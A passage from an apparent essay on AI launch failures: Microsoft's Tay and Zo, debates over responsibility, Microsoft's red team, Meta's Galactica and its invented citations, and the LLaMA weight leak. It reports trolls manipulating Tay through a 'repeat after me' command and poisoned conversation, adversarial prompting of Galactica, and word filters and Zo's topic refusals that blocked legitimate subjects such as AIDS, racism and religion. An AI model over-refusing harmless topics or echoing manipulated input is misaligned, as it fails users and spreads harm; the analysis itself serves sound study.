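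Zo also dismissed a remark that a song had played at the writer's bar mitzvah, yet it replied pleasantly when she mentioned going to church. If she kept raising a forbidden subject, it left the conversation. The piece reports a selection of chats and does not count how often this happened. Still, the two messages about bullying differed only in that one mentioned being Muslim, and Zo worded its refusal in several ways, so a random bad reply is unlikely to be the explanation.

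Developers often build such restrictions from a list of words, a method that *Let’s Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O’Hara and Taylor, 2018) criticises in detail. In its simplest form, the program rejects any message that contains a forbidden string of letters. A short string catches many variants of a slur, but it also catches harmless words that contain it. The developer of one public word list said he was willing to lose "Pakistan" and "homogenous" as a result. Schlesinger and colleagues object that a chatbot with such a list makes an entire country and its diaspora invisible.

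They also argue that deleting words cannot remove racism, because racism does not consist of particular words. One of their conversations with Zo, about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, illustrates this. When they asked Zo, with a typing error, what it thought of the group, it answered "Choctaw", the name of a Native American people. They found this discriminatory because it treated one indigenous people as interchangeable with another. A word list would not have stopped the reply, since "Choctaw" is not an offensive word.

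Zo also broke its own rules in 2017, when it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". It said this in its fourth message, after the reporter had asked about healthcare. Microsoft said such answers were rare and that it had taken action to prevent them. The company had attributed Tay's failure to coordinated attempts to corrupt it, but said it had seen no such attempts with Zo.

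The restrictions thus blocked harmless messages and missed some offensive replies. A company has an incentive to worry more about offensive replies, because a screenshot of a chatbot insulting a religion makes news, while a Muslim teenager who gets a cold answer will probably just stop chatting. Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation, but would not say why a bar mitzvah was a problem. Shortly after Quartz asked for comment, Zo became somewhat milder and tried to change the subject when the writer mentioned Jews or Arabs, though it still left the chat if she persisted.

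Schlesinger and colleagues proposed two other ways to avoid a second Tay. They wanted developers to collect many kinds of conversation about race and train chatbots on them. They also suggested groups of specialised chatbots that could pass a conversation to one another when it went beyond one chatbot's speciality. They had not tested either idea, and they acknowledged that collecting the conversations would take a lot of human labour.

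Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, described a more modest solution to Quartz. She said the company's chatbots could remember details within one conversation, but a human had to approve anything they learned before they used it with other people. She also said that trolls from 4chan had organised several failed attempts to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku. Kunze was describing her own product, but the design does address the danger of learning from users, without forbidding anyone to mention their religion. It doesn't help with offensive material already in the training data.

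Zo lasted much longer than Tay. Microsoft withdrew it service by service between March and September 2019, nearly three years after its launch.

### Who was responsible for Tay

Several scholars took up the question of who was to blame, which journalists and Twitter users had argued over in the first week. In *Tay is you*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) argue that responsibility requires agency and rationality, so the chatbot cannot be to blame and someone else must answer for what it does.

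In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) recalls a conference at which Tony Veale, who made Twitter bots, insisted that anyone who held him responsible for them did not understand agency. Bryson, who works on AI ethics, replied that a program can be an agent, in the sense that it acts, without being a moral agent. She thought Microsoft should have known better, since other developers already worked to a higher standard, but she gave it credit for taking responsibility for its mistake.

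*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) takes the most demanding view of Microsoft's duties. It argues that developers of "learning software", meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions, must expect surprises and prepare for them, and that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse. Developers of ordinary software finish and test it, then release a fixed version. When it fails, someone can usually trace the failure to the code. Learning software keeps changing after its release, so its developers cannot be confident about how it will behave.

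On this view, Microsoft deserves little credit for shutting Tay down quickly, because the harm had already been done. Miller and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft had noticed the offensive posts itself or had waited until the public complained. They think staff should have monitored Tay closely enough to keep any offensive post from appearing, which would also have left the attackers unsure whether their methods worked.

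They make four demands of anyone who lets learning software learn from the public:

- The developer should control the environment in which the software first learns, and use volunteers.
- The law should protect the public, with something like the review boards that approve university research on people.
- The developer should be open about what it does not know about the system.
- Testing should be longer and safeguards stronger than for ordinary software.

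In a September 2016 interview with Quartz, Nadella defended Tay as a research project that nobody had expected to be perfect, and said the media no longer distinguished a prototype from a finished product. This defence conflicts with the first two demands. Miller and colleagues would answer that a research project involving people needs more supervision than a product launch. They write that a university proposing the same experiment would probably have had trouble getting it past a review board.

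They write that Tay was easily led to take on the rhetoric of the people who manipulated it, but nobody has published evidence that it carried a phrase from one user to another. Many of the worst posts came from the "repeat after me" command, which may have been a fixed rule. If so, it was entirely predictable, and the special dangers of learning software would not explain those posts. That would hardly excuse Microsoft, because it would mean the company failed to meet the ordinary standard of testing, let alone a higher one.

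Neff and Nagy attribute Tay's behaviour to the program and its users together. They use the term "symbiotic agency" to mean that people act through a program, and that what the program does depends in turn on the people who use it. For example, a troll needed Tay to get his slogan posted under Microsoft's name, and Tay would not have posted it without him. Neff and Nagy criticise Lee for expressing the common view that people should use a technology as its designers intended and are at fault if they don't.

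These positions are partly compatible, because Neff and Nagy describe how the actions of many people led to an outcome, while Miller and colleagues ask who had a duty to prevent it. A troll is to blame for the slogan he dictates, but only Microsoft could test Tay, limit what it published or switch it off. The duty to foresee trolls therefore falls mainly on Microsoft. Miller and colleagues had already written in 2008 that the people who buy, train and deploy such systems share responsibility with their designers.

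### What Microsoft changed

In the same interview, Nadella said that one of his biggest lessons from Tay was that AI must be able to withstand attacks. He compared the episode to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. A "corpus attack", as he called it, pollutes the text a system learns from. The comparison makes the problem sound more routine than it is, because polluted text can look like normal conversation and is then harder to notice than a flood of traffic. Careful trolls made Meta's experimental filter do more harm than good.

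Nadella also wondered whether a company should first launch a system on a different body of text and watch what happened. Digital Trends lists the rules for AI that he published in 2016, one of which requires accountability "so that humans can undo unintended harm". Tay had shown how hard it can be to undo harm caused by published words. In *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*, Shepherd reported that Nadella said at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* that Tay had strongly influenced Microsoft's design principles and that the company had to be able to foresee such attacks.

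Microsoft has given few details of the technical changes. Its *Prepare for the implications of responsible AI* mentions advanced content filters and "supervisors" for systems that learn automatically, and says that later products such as Bing Chat built on these insights. It does not explain what a supervisor does.

Microsoft created a committee on responsible AI in 2017, adopted a set of AI principles in 2018 and later opened an Office of Responsible AI. Tay may have contributed to these changes, but the company was selling far more AI by then and would have needed such bodies anyway.

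The same caution applies to Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) says the team grew out of the company's existing red teams. At first it looked mainly for conventional security holes and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. Offensive output became a larger part of its work later. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

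Its purpose is to find out how a product could cause harm in real use. The testers start with a harm and work backwards to how someone might cause it, considering what the system can do and where people will use it. They act as ordinary users as well as attackers, because a system can fail someone who means no harm. They report the weaknesses they find, and the product team has to fix them.

This method suits a case like Tay. A tester who started from the worst outcome, a racist post under Microsoft's name, would have looked for every way a user could influence what Tay published, and would have checked a command to repeat text early. The stress tests that Lee described in 2016 started instead from the aim of a pleasant conversation.

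Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. They recommend testing the whole product, since a model that seems safe on its own may be unsafe once a company connects it to other software. They consider standard safety tests insufficient because these measure kinds of harm that are already known. The team uses software to test more possibilities but still considers human judgment crucial.

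The number of operations does not measure how much Microsoft's testing misses. The red team was about five years old when the company launched Bing Chat in February 2023, yet Microsoft still had to limit the length of the chatbot's conversations soon afterwards. The last of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

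## Galactica in November 2022: what Meta tested and what scientists found in three days

Galactica came from Papers with Code, a small team at Meta that ran a website of the same name. The site, which Meta bought in 2019, matched machine learning papers with their code. Ross Taylor co-founded the site and led the research on Galactica. In the 2024 interview *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he told Lambert that only seven or eight people had worked on the model and that language models had not been a priority for Meta at the time.

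The team wanted to replace the search engine as the way to access scientific literature. A search engine returns documents that a person still has to read and combine. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued that a language model trained on the literature could do some of this work. It might write reviews and encyclopedia articles, or find an unnoticed connection between two fields. The team also had an agreement with Overleaf, an online service on which scientists write papers, for an assistant that would supply citations on request.

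### How Galactica wrote a citation

Taylor and colleagues trained five versions of the model, the largest with 120 billion weights. The training text contained 106 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 83% of it came from the 48 million papers, and most of the rest came from computer code, reference works, and databases of subjects such as proteins and chemical compounds. Only 1% came from a general crawl of the web, the main source for most other language models. The collection was small for the field, so the team trained the model on it more than four times. They hoped that careful selection would make up for the small quantity.

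The team also put special markers around every citation in the training text. For example, where a paper mentioned long short-term memory, a type of neural network, the text had an opening marker, the title *Long Short-Term Memory*, the surname of its first author, Hochreiter, and a closing marker. After enough examples, the model could write an opening marker wherever a citation seemed likely, then fill in a title and a surname.

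Galactica generated the titles of the papers it cited the same way it generated the rest of its text, without looking anything up. If its training text had cited a paper often, it usually gave the real title. Otherwise, it could invent a title and follow it with the name of a real researcher. The team had considered identifying each paper by a code number instead. Titles made citations more accurate, but they also made the smaller versions of the model more likely to invent papers.

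### What the paper measured

Most of the paper's results compare Galactica with other language models, and Galactica usually scored higher. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, it wrote out 68.2% of them correctly, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On a set of hard mathematics problems it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size.

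Many of Galactica's winning scores were still poor for anyone relying on its answers. It named the right constellation for a galaxy cluster 24.2% of the time and the right group for a mineral 29.4% of the time, and both scores beat every rival in the test.

Taylor and colleagues also gave the model the formulas of 17,052 chemical compounds and asked for their systematic names. It got 39.2% right, and another 9.2% of its answers were not valid names. The rest, about half, were valid names for the wrong molecule. A chemist who saw only the name could not have told that it was wrong, and scientists later made much the same complaint about Galactica's prose.

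The team tested the model's citations in three ways. In the first two tests, the model had to name the paper that introduced a particular concept, first in machine learning and then in other fields. In the third, it read a passage from a paper held back from its training, ending just before a citation, and had to name the cited work. The team also ran ordinary search programs on the same questions.

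| Citation test | Questions | Largest Galactica model | Best search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in machine learning | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts in other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Passages from papers | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Galactica's lead is large, and Taylor and colleagues took it as a sign that language models would become a valuable tool for exploring the literature. But the scores count two different kinds of mistake equally. A search program can return only papers in its index, so its wrong answers are real papers that the user can open and reject. Galactica could return a paper that did not exist.

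The team tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, an earlier Meta model with 175 billion weights. The team called this performance low and concluded that bad text cannot be the only reason language models struggle with such questions, since Galactica did badly even after training on carefully chosen text.

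The team measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so a model with no tendency either way would score 50. Galactica scored 60.5, GPT-3 67.2 and OPT 69.5. Galactica did worse than GPT-3 on stereotypes about age and sexual orientation, but better in the other seven categories.

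Galactica also wrote much less abusive text than the other models when the team had it continue 5,000 opening phrases, but each continuation was only 20 tokens (roughly 15 words) long. The public demonstration generated whole articles on titles that users chose, so the test could not show what an article on a bigoted title would look like.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledged some of these problems in the paper, writing that the model still favoured popular papers and would probably need additions before anyone used it in production. They also called for a way to verify that a model's output was correct, which they described as "critical for production applications". They listed this as future work, and Meta opened the demonstration without it.

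### Ten citations at 36.6%

The test on passages from papers is closest to what a scientist would want from a writing assistant. Galactica's accuracy on that test was 36.6%. If it supplied ten citations for a new paper at that rate, three or four would match the author's own choices on average. If the citations were independent, the chance that all ten matched would be about 4 in 100,000. Even at 69.1%, the best of the three scores, the chance would be about 1 in 40.

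Citations within one paper are not really independent. They tend to concern one subject, and a model trained on plenty of text about that subject will do better on all ten, so the true chance of a perfect list is probably higher.

A citation that doesn't match may also be a real paper, and even a good choice, because authors often have several suitable works to cite. Taylor told Lambert that when the model did not know a specific source, it sometimes cited a general review of the field instead. At least 36.6% of the citations in this test were therefore real papers, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the others Galactica invented.

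### From the paper to the public demonstration

A year after the launch, Taylor wrote an account of what had gone wrong, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2023). Taylor said the team had been overstretched and had "lost situational awareness" by releasing a base model "without checks". He wrote that they had known what critics might say but had overlooked the obvious under the workload.

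Galactica had seen some examples of questions and answers during its training, but like any base model it continued documents. Lambert recalled that a plain request for a poem about a sad goldfish would not work, but that the model did very well if the user wrote the request as a heading. This also explains the article on the benefits of eating crushed glass. A document with that heading would most likely go on to list benefits, so Galactica listed some.

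Taylor said the team had also turned the demonstration's "temperature" setting up to 0.7 to improve the prose, which made the citations worse.

Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next fragment. The software raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidates start at 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 69%, 26% and 5%. A temperature close to zero would make the first candidate almost certain.

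Some variety is good for prose, because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways and a model that always picks the most likely one tends to repeat itself, but a title has only one correct wording. If a title is twelve fragments long and the model picks the correct fragment 95% of the time at each step, it would get the whole title right only 54% of the time. If it always picked the most likely fragment, and that fragment was always correct, it would get the title right every time.

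Taylor concluded that people were wrong to decide that a language model could not write citations, and that the fault lay more in how the team had set up the demonstration. He is probably right that the temperature made things worse, but he gave no accuracy figures for either setting. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because in the paper's own test Galactica failed to produce the citation the author had chosen nearly two-thirds of the time.

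Because markers opened and closed each citation, the team could have had the software lower the temperature only within citations. The software could also have checked every cited title against the index of papers that the team had built for its search programs. That would have caught many invented papers, but not false statements about real ones.

Instead, the team relied on warnings. Taylor counted four disclaimers on the site about hallucinations. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* quotes one that offered "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output" and describes another warning that text might look authentic and confident but still be wrong. Taylor called this a "good faith" assumption that people would see what the model could do if the team shared it with all its faults.

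The team also opened the model to everyone to learn what scientists would ask, because real questions would help it train a later version to follow instructions. Taylor told Lambert that a demonstration might be premature but would bring in a lot of information quickly. He said the team of eight, competing with some 200 people at OpenAI, felt it had to take risks. In the earlier statement he described the plan as "a free goal we gave to journalists", who asked about things outside the model's field. He added that the team should have known better.

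### Two days or three

Meta opened the demonstration on Tuesday 15 November 2022. It closed the site early on Thursday 17 November, according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*. The site was online for about two days, spread over three calendar days. MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) counts the calendar days, while Gizmodo and CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022) count the time online.

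Complaints began within hours of the launch. Michael Black, the most widely quoted critic, joined late. His first message is dated 17 November in Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022).

### What people asked it

Black directs the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. He asked Galactica about subjects he knew and wrote that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Some answers attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers or linked to nonexistent code repositories.

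Snoswell and Burgess reported in The Conversation that they also asked Galactica to explain technical ideas from their own fields. It used the right jargon but got details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. They pointed out that an explanation only an expert can check is no use to the people who need it.

These people found faults by asking the sort of question the system was supposed to answer, without having to trick it. They recognized the errors because they already knew the subject. A student asking the same thing would probably have received the same errors without noticing.

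Their questions may have been harder than average, since specialists ask about specialised topics and Galactica's developers had warned that it hallucinated more about rarely cited ideas. A commenter on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog posted an unedited article that Galactica had written on word embeddings, a common way of representing words as lists of numbers. The article explains the basic idea correctly, though it refers to itself as a paper and the commenter had asked for a Wikipedia article. But research is specialised, so a tool for scientists has to handle specialised questions.

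The demonstration's error rate is unknown because none of the critics asked a fixed list of questions and counted the errors. Black described "a few" of his experiments, and his phrase "in all cases" refers to all the cases he tried.

Other users made requests with no scientific purpose. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* mentions requests about land squids and the highest prime number, which doesn't exist because there are infinitely many primes. One user generated a history of bears in space. Taylor enjoyed some of these outputs, including a theorem on finding a girlfriend, but thought other people had been malicious.

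Some of the requests were deliberately offensive. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* reports that Tristan Greene, a reporter for the technology site The Next Web, set out to get bigoted and harmful articles from the model. Meta's Yann LeCun later complained that people had asked it about the benefits of antisemitism.

The absurd requests show that Galactica wrote as confidently about nonsense as about real science. But they are weaker evidence of harm, because anyone who asks for a history of bears in space knows the answer is fiction. The errors Black found are more worrying, since a reader could easily believe them.

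One of Galactica's worst outputs came after a user asked about linguistic prejudice, a legitimate subject of research. According to Gizmodo, the reply included the claim that Black people "don't have a language of their own". A linguist preparing a lecture could have typed the same request, although Ars Technica described the people who tested Galactica as "adversarial users".

### The word filter

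The demonstration had one check on what people could ask, a filter that rejected certain requests and displayed a reminder that Galactica was a scientific language model. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, found that the filter blocked "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS".

People studying HIV or racial inequality therefore could not use the demo for their work, while Greene could get his articles. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* adds that the filter blocked requests about naked mole rats, presumably because of the word "naked", but let dangerous requests through. Microsoft's later chatbot Zo, which avoided whole subjects, had the same two faults.

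When Lambert suggested that any public demonstration needs a list of blocked words, Taylor replied that Galactica had one and that it caused a backlash of its own, because it excluded words that were not offensive in context. "It's not a win-win situation," he said. His point is fair for word lists, but it does not apply to checking whether a cited paper exists, which has nothing to do with offence.

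### The arguments over what Meta had released

Black mainly feared that Galactica would contaminate the scientific record, because it produced text that was hard to distinguish from genuine science and attached real names to it. He wrote that "grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science" and warned of "an era of deep scientific fakes".

LeCun thought such fears were greatly exaggerated. He replied to critics in the comments under Gelman's post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work he hypes*. He called Galactica a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what an author is likely to type next, including references, tables and formulas. He wrote that blaming it for articles on eating glass was like calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab someone with them.

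Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, described Galactica in almost the same terms as LeCun. He told CNET that it worked like the game in which someone starts a sentence and lets autocomplete finish the story. He disagreed with LeCun about how Meta had presented the model, complaining that the company had promoted it as a way to get facts.

The record supports Bergstrom on that point. On launch day, LeCun tweeted that Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". ZEE5's *Meta trained an AI on over 48 million science papers* quotes the website's invitation to "explore the literature, ask scientific questions, write scientific code". Visitors could request a literature review or lecture notes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, by a critic who tried the demonstration, calls LeCun's claim "simply false".

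A predictive keyboard is a much safer product, because its user is already writing the paper and can reject a bad suggestion. Taylor and colleagues had used Galactica this way to recommend missing citations for their own paper, and the planned assistant for Overleaf would have worked similarly. The public site instead generated complete documents for anyone who visited.

Gelman also questioned LeCun's complaint about misuse. LeCun had written that the demonstration was for people to "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback". Gelman answered that asking the model for the benefits of antisemitism did exactly that, and that he didn't understand what it meant to abuse a model. He still thought the program was impressive and wanted Meta to put it back online.

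Other critics objected to using any language model as a source of knowledge. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that he was "astounded and unsurprised". He argued that language models have no knowledge beyond the patterns they capture in strings of words, and that these patterns give a false impression of intelligence. If he is right, better warnings or a lower temperature would not have solved the problem.

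Earlier that year, Shah had written a paper on search with the linguist Emily Bender, one of the scholars who in 2021 had popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" for models that produce convincing text without understanding it. A week after the launch, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to Galactica. The description of the episode, *Stochastic Parrot Galactica* (2023), calls the model a "bullshit science paper generator".

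Taylor found it ironic that critics said Galactica had no grounding in reality. When the model translated a chemical formula into a name, the team could see which parts of the formula influenced each part of the name. For example, as it wrote "amino", it gave most weight to the atoms that make up an amino group. Nobody had trained it specifically to do this. A commenter on Gelman's blog asked how a model that only generated nonsense could do well on multiple-choice questions and mathematics.

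The chemistry result is good evidence that Galactica had learned more than which words usually go together. Shah's argument was too strong if it meant that such a model can learn nothing about its subject. But Galactica still gave the wrong name for about six compounds in ten, and it was far too unreliable for the use Meta had advertised.

In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng took a position between the two camps. He called the team's work impressive and asked people to treat the team with more respect. He also saw a risk of large-scale fakery and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the launch, perhaps including trials with a limited group.

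Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had helped create two of the tests in Galactica's paper, told CNET that Meta should add filters and look for this kind of misuse before a release. He noted that Meta's AI division had no safety team, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw desirable uses for the system but thought Meta should have studied real users first.

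Limited trials with a few hundred invited scientists would have suited the team's purpose. The scientists would have asked the research questions Taylor wanted and fewer about bears in space. They would probably also have found the invented references, since Black found some in only a few attempts.

LeCun, Ng and Taylor all believed that distrust of Meta had made the reaction worse. Ng pointed out that Stability AI, a much smaller company, had released an image generator with few safeguards and faced little criticism. He did not think this difference in treatment was necessarily unfair, because a company's record matters and a large company can spread a product faster. Taylor doubted that even a better model would have helped. ChatGPT launched two weeks after Galactica and became a success, although it also made things up. However, the two differed in much more than their makers' reputations.

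Journalists compared the launch to Microsoft's failure with Tay six years earlier. In a passage that the blogger Hasnain (2022) reposted, MIT Technology Review called the episode "not quite Meta's Tay moment" but accused Meta of the same naivety. Shah predicted there that big companies would keep making such launches, partly because each feared that another would do it first. Taylor's account supports this explanation, since he told Lambert that his team had wanted to be first.

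In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) attribute the gap between Meta's promotion and the model's "abysmal outputs" to the way the model works. They also argue that language models cannot produce strong abductions, meaning inferences from an observation to a good explanation of it, and so cannot automate the search for hypotheses. Finally, they argue that using a model to select which papers scientists see could steer research and leave less room for lucky discoveries.

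The first argument fits Galactica's design, since the model wrote references the same way it wrote everything else. The second is about language models in general, and one early model's failure is not enough to support it. The third has some support in the paper's own results, which show that even the largest version cited popular papers too often. Taylor said the team measured this bias because they had worried about a "rich get richer" effect in Overleaf. They found that the bias shrank as the model grew. A search engine that ranks papers by citations has a similar effect, so the question is whether a language model would make it worse.

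Black's prediction looks more plausible now than it did to LeCun in 2022, although Galactica was withdrawn too soon to fulfil it. In June 2026, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) described how AI-generated text and references had got into official documents and embarrassed governments. Later that year, preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) highlighted a large-scale study of citations to papers that do not exist.

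### Why the demonstration closed

In its public notice, Meta thanked people for their feedback but gave no reason for the pause. People at the company later gave explanations that do not entirely agree. The model's weights stayed available.

LeCun said the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter" that it took the demonstration down. In comments on Gelman's blog, he said the decision came from the people who had built Galactica, not from public relations, marketing or the management of Meta's research laboratory.

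Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave a different reason a year later. She told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had closed the demonstration "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said Galactica had always been a research project with a "low-key release", but people had expected a product that would write their papers. She added that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations and had not supplied a guide to responsible use.

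Both explanations could be true, since a distressed team might also have worried about misleading people. But LeCun attributed the decision to the team and blamed the critics' tone, whereas Pineau conceded that the critics had a point. The expectation she described came partly from Meta, given what LeCun had tweeted on the first day. And if Meta withdrew Galactica to avoid misleading people, it must have concluded that four disclaimers were not enough.

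Pineau also told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores slightly support this claim, but they come from questions with fixed answers. The paper's main results do not compare how often models invented facts when writing long articles.

Taylor's account raises doubts about both explanations. He told Lambert that the criticism had been overblown and had reached a critical point where things "didn't work out". He added that there was more to the closure, though he was not sure he could discuss it, and that people would be amazed if they knew "the true reasons".

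Taylor led the research, so he was in a position to know, and if LeCun was right about who made the decision, Taylor was probably one of them. But his hint is not evidence of any particular reason. He might have meant pressure from inside the company, a legal problem or something no outsider has thought of. The public criticism came before the closure and probably contributed to it, but only people at Meta can say whether it was the deciding factor.

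## Published weights that outlast a withdrawal, from Galactica to Gemma

Meta closed Galactica's website on 17 November 2022 but left the model's weights on Hugging Face, and people were still downloading them in 2026. Microsoft and Google have since taken down models that people had already downloaded.

### Galactica's files after the closure

Galactica's team published its code on the day the demonstration opened. *Model API for GALACTICA*, an entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of software projects, gives the creation date as 15 November 2022. The Hugging Face page for the largest version followed on 16 November.

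That page had an inference widget, a box where visitors could type text for the model to continue, running on Hugging Face's computers. According to the page's edit history (Hugging Face, 2022), a Hugging Face employee disabled the widget on 18 November, the day after Meta closed its Galactica website, but the page stayed up. On 6 December a user called mkardas, presumably Marcin Kardas, one of the model's developers, added a logo, so the team had evidently not disowned the model.

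The team released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and the weights under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone copy, alter and share them for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. A licensor cannot revoke the Creative Commons licence from people who follow its terms. By releasing the weights this way, Meta gave up both the legal right and the practical means to recall them from those people.

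In July 2026, Hugging Face showed 701 downloads of the largest version of Galactica over the previous month. One program can account for many downloads, so this is not a count of people. The figure also excludes the four smaller versions, which are much easier to run.

Copies also exist outside Meta's account. For example, jacobthebanana's *galactica-6.7b* offers the version with 6.7 billion weights, converted for different software. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, listed the smallest version in Hugging Face's *facebook-galactica-125m*, a catalogue entry last updated in May 2023.

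The model has become easier to run since 2022. Its page now includes commands for vLLM, a free program released in 2023 for running language models.

Closing the website still had a large effect. Anyone could type a title on the site and receive an article, but running the downloaded model takes some programming knowledge and, for the largest version, very expensive hardware. If Meta's aim was to keep casual visitors from being misled, as Joelle Pineau said, the closure largely achieved it. She told VentureBeat a year later that she still got many requests for the model.

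### What scientists built with the weights

In *GeoGalactica*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained the 30-billion-weight version of Galactica further on 65 billion tokens of geoscience text, then on a million question-and-answer examples. Galactica's own team had hoped to do the latter using questions from the public. The paper warns that the new model may hallucinate. An appendix contains research papers the model wrote, the kind of output that had angered scientists in 2022.

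Chemists have used Galactica more. Its training text included two million molecules, written as strings of letters and symbols, so it had already learned much about what a valid molecule looks like. In *Small Molecule Optimization with Large Language Models*, Guevorguian, Bedrosian and colleagues (2024) trained the two smallest versions on a further 110 million molecules and used them to search for new molecules. Each model proposes variants of the best molecules so far, a separate program scores them, and the highest-scoring ones go into the next round.

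The researchers tried this on a benchmark of 23 search problems, each worth up to one point. Their two models based on Galactica scored 16.9 and 17.2 in total, while the best earlier method they considered comparable scored 16.7. Their third model, built on Google's Gemma, scored 17.5. They also trained a model of the smallest size from scratch, and it did worse on every test of chemical properties than the one that started with Galactica's weights.

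Galactica can still outperform newer models at this work. In *Collaborative Expert LLMs Guided Multi-Objective Molecular Optimization*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) needed a language model that could redesign a molecule to have particular properties while keeping its core. They gave the same further training to Galactica and two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Galactica beat both on all four of their measures, although the other models were nearly two years newer. The researchers attribute this to the scientific text Galactica was trained on.

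*LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B*, by Yu, Baker and colleagues, is another chemistry model based on Galactica. As late as November 2026, *Classical structural priors improve neural molecular representations in molecule language models* reported experiments in which Galactica's second-smallest version learned to describe molecules in words.

Galactica's main fault matters less when the model proposes molecules. A program can reject an impossible molecule in a fraction of a second and estimate the properties of a possible one, so a bad suggestion does little harm. The public demonstration had no such check on its articles. Written descriptions of molecules, like the articles, can be fluent but wrong.

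### LLaMA and the application form

Meta announced its next language model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes this as "publicly releasing" the model, but people had to apply for the weights. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Meta would consider applications case by case, and that the licence permitted only research, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academics and people working with governments were among those who could apply.

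When someone asked Yann LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form, he blamed the reception of Galactica, which Meta had made available to everyone. According to VentureBeat, he said that "people threw vitriol at our face" and that those people told Meta the model would destroy the fabric of society. Pineau was calmer, but she also said that if she released Galactica again, "we would just manage the release".

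Meta did not offer LLaMA as a public chatbot, but it did distribute the model's weights, with restrictions on who received them. Leaving out the chatbot made sense as a response to the outcry over Galactica, which had been about what the public got the website to write. The approach made less sense as a way of keeping control of the model, because Meta had been able to take down Galactica's website but could not take back weights once others had them.

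The restrictions held for a week. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan on 3 March. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete.

shawwn (2023), a machine learning researcher who goes by that name online, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge that he later published. His download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the pieces that had already arrived. One of them contained the download link that Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. It still worked, and it was much faster than the torrent. He told everyone about it.

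Meta disabled the link within two hours. At about two in the morning, shawwn began uploading the model to a storage service that did not charge for downloads. Ninety minutes later he had a complete copy online, and he assumed that thousands of people had used it. These times are his own recollection, given within three days of the leak. If they are right, Meta's quick response made almost no difference.

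On Monday 6 March, Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it would keep its release strategy, as Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. It also sent takedown requests. In one, dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove shawwn's project, which contained a script for downloading LLaMA. GitHub applied the request to 403 projects, the original and other users' copies. This made LLaMA harder to find but did not delete it from anyone's computer.

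Meta could make this complaint because LLaMA's licence did not allow people to pass the weights on. It had no similar complaint about non-commercial copies of Galactica. The form therefore gave Meta a legal claim against people who shared the file, and probably a way to trace the leak, though finding the leaker would not have recovered the file. According to shawwn, Meta had a list of the links it had issued and could compare them with the one in the torrent.

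### Why one recipient is enough

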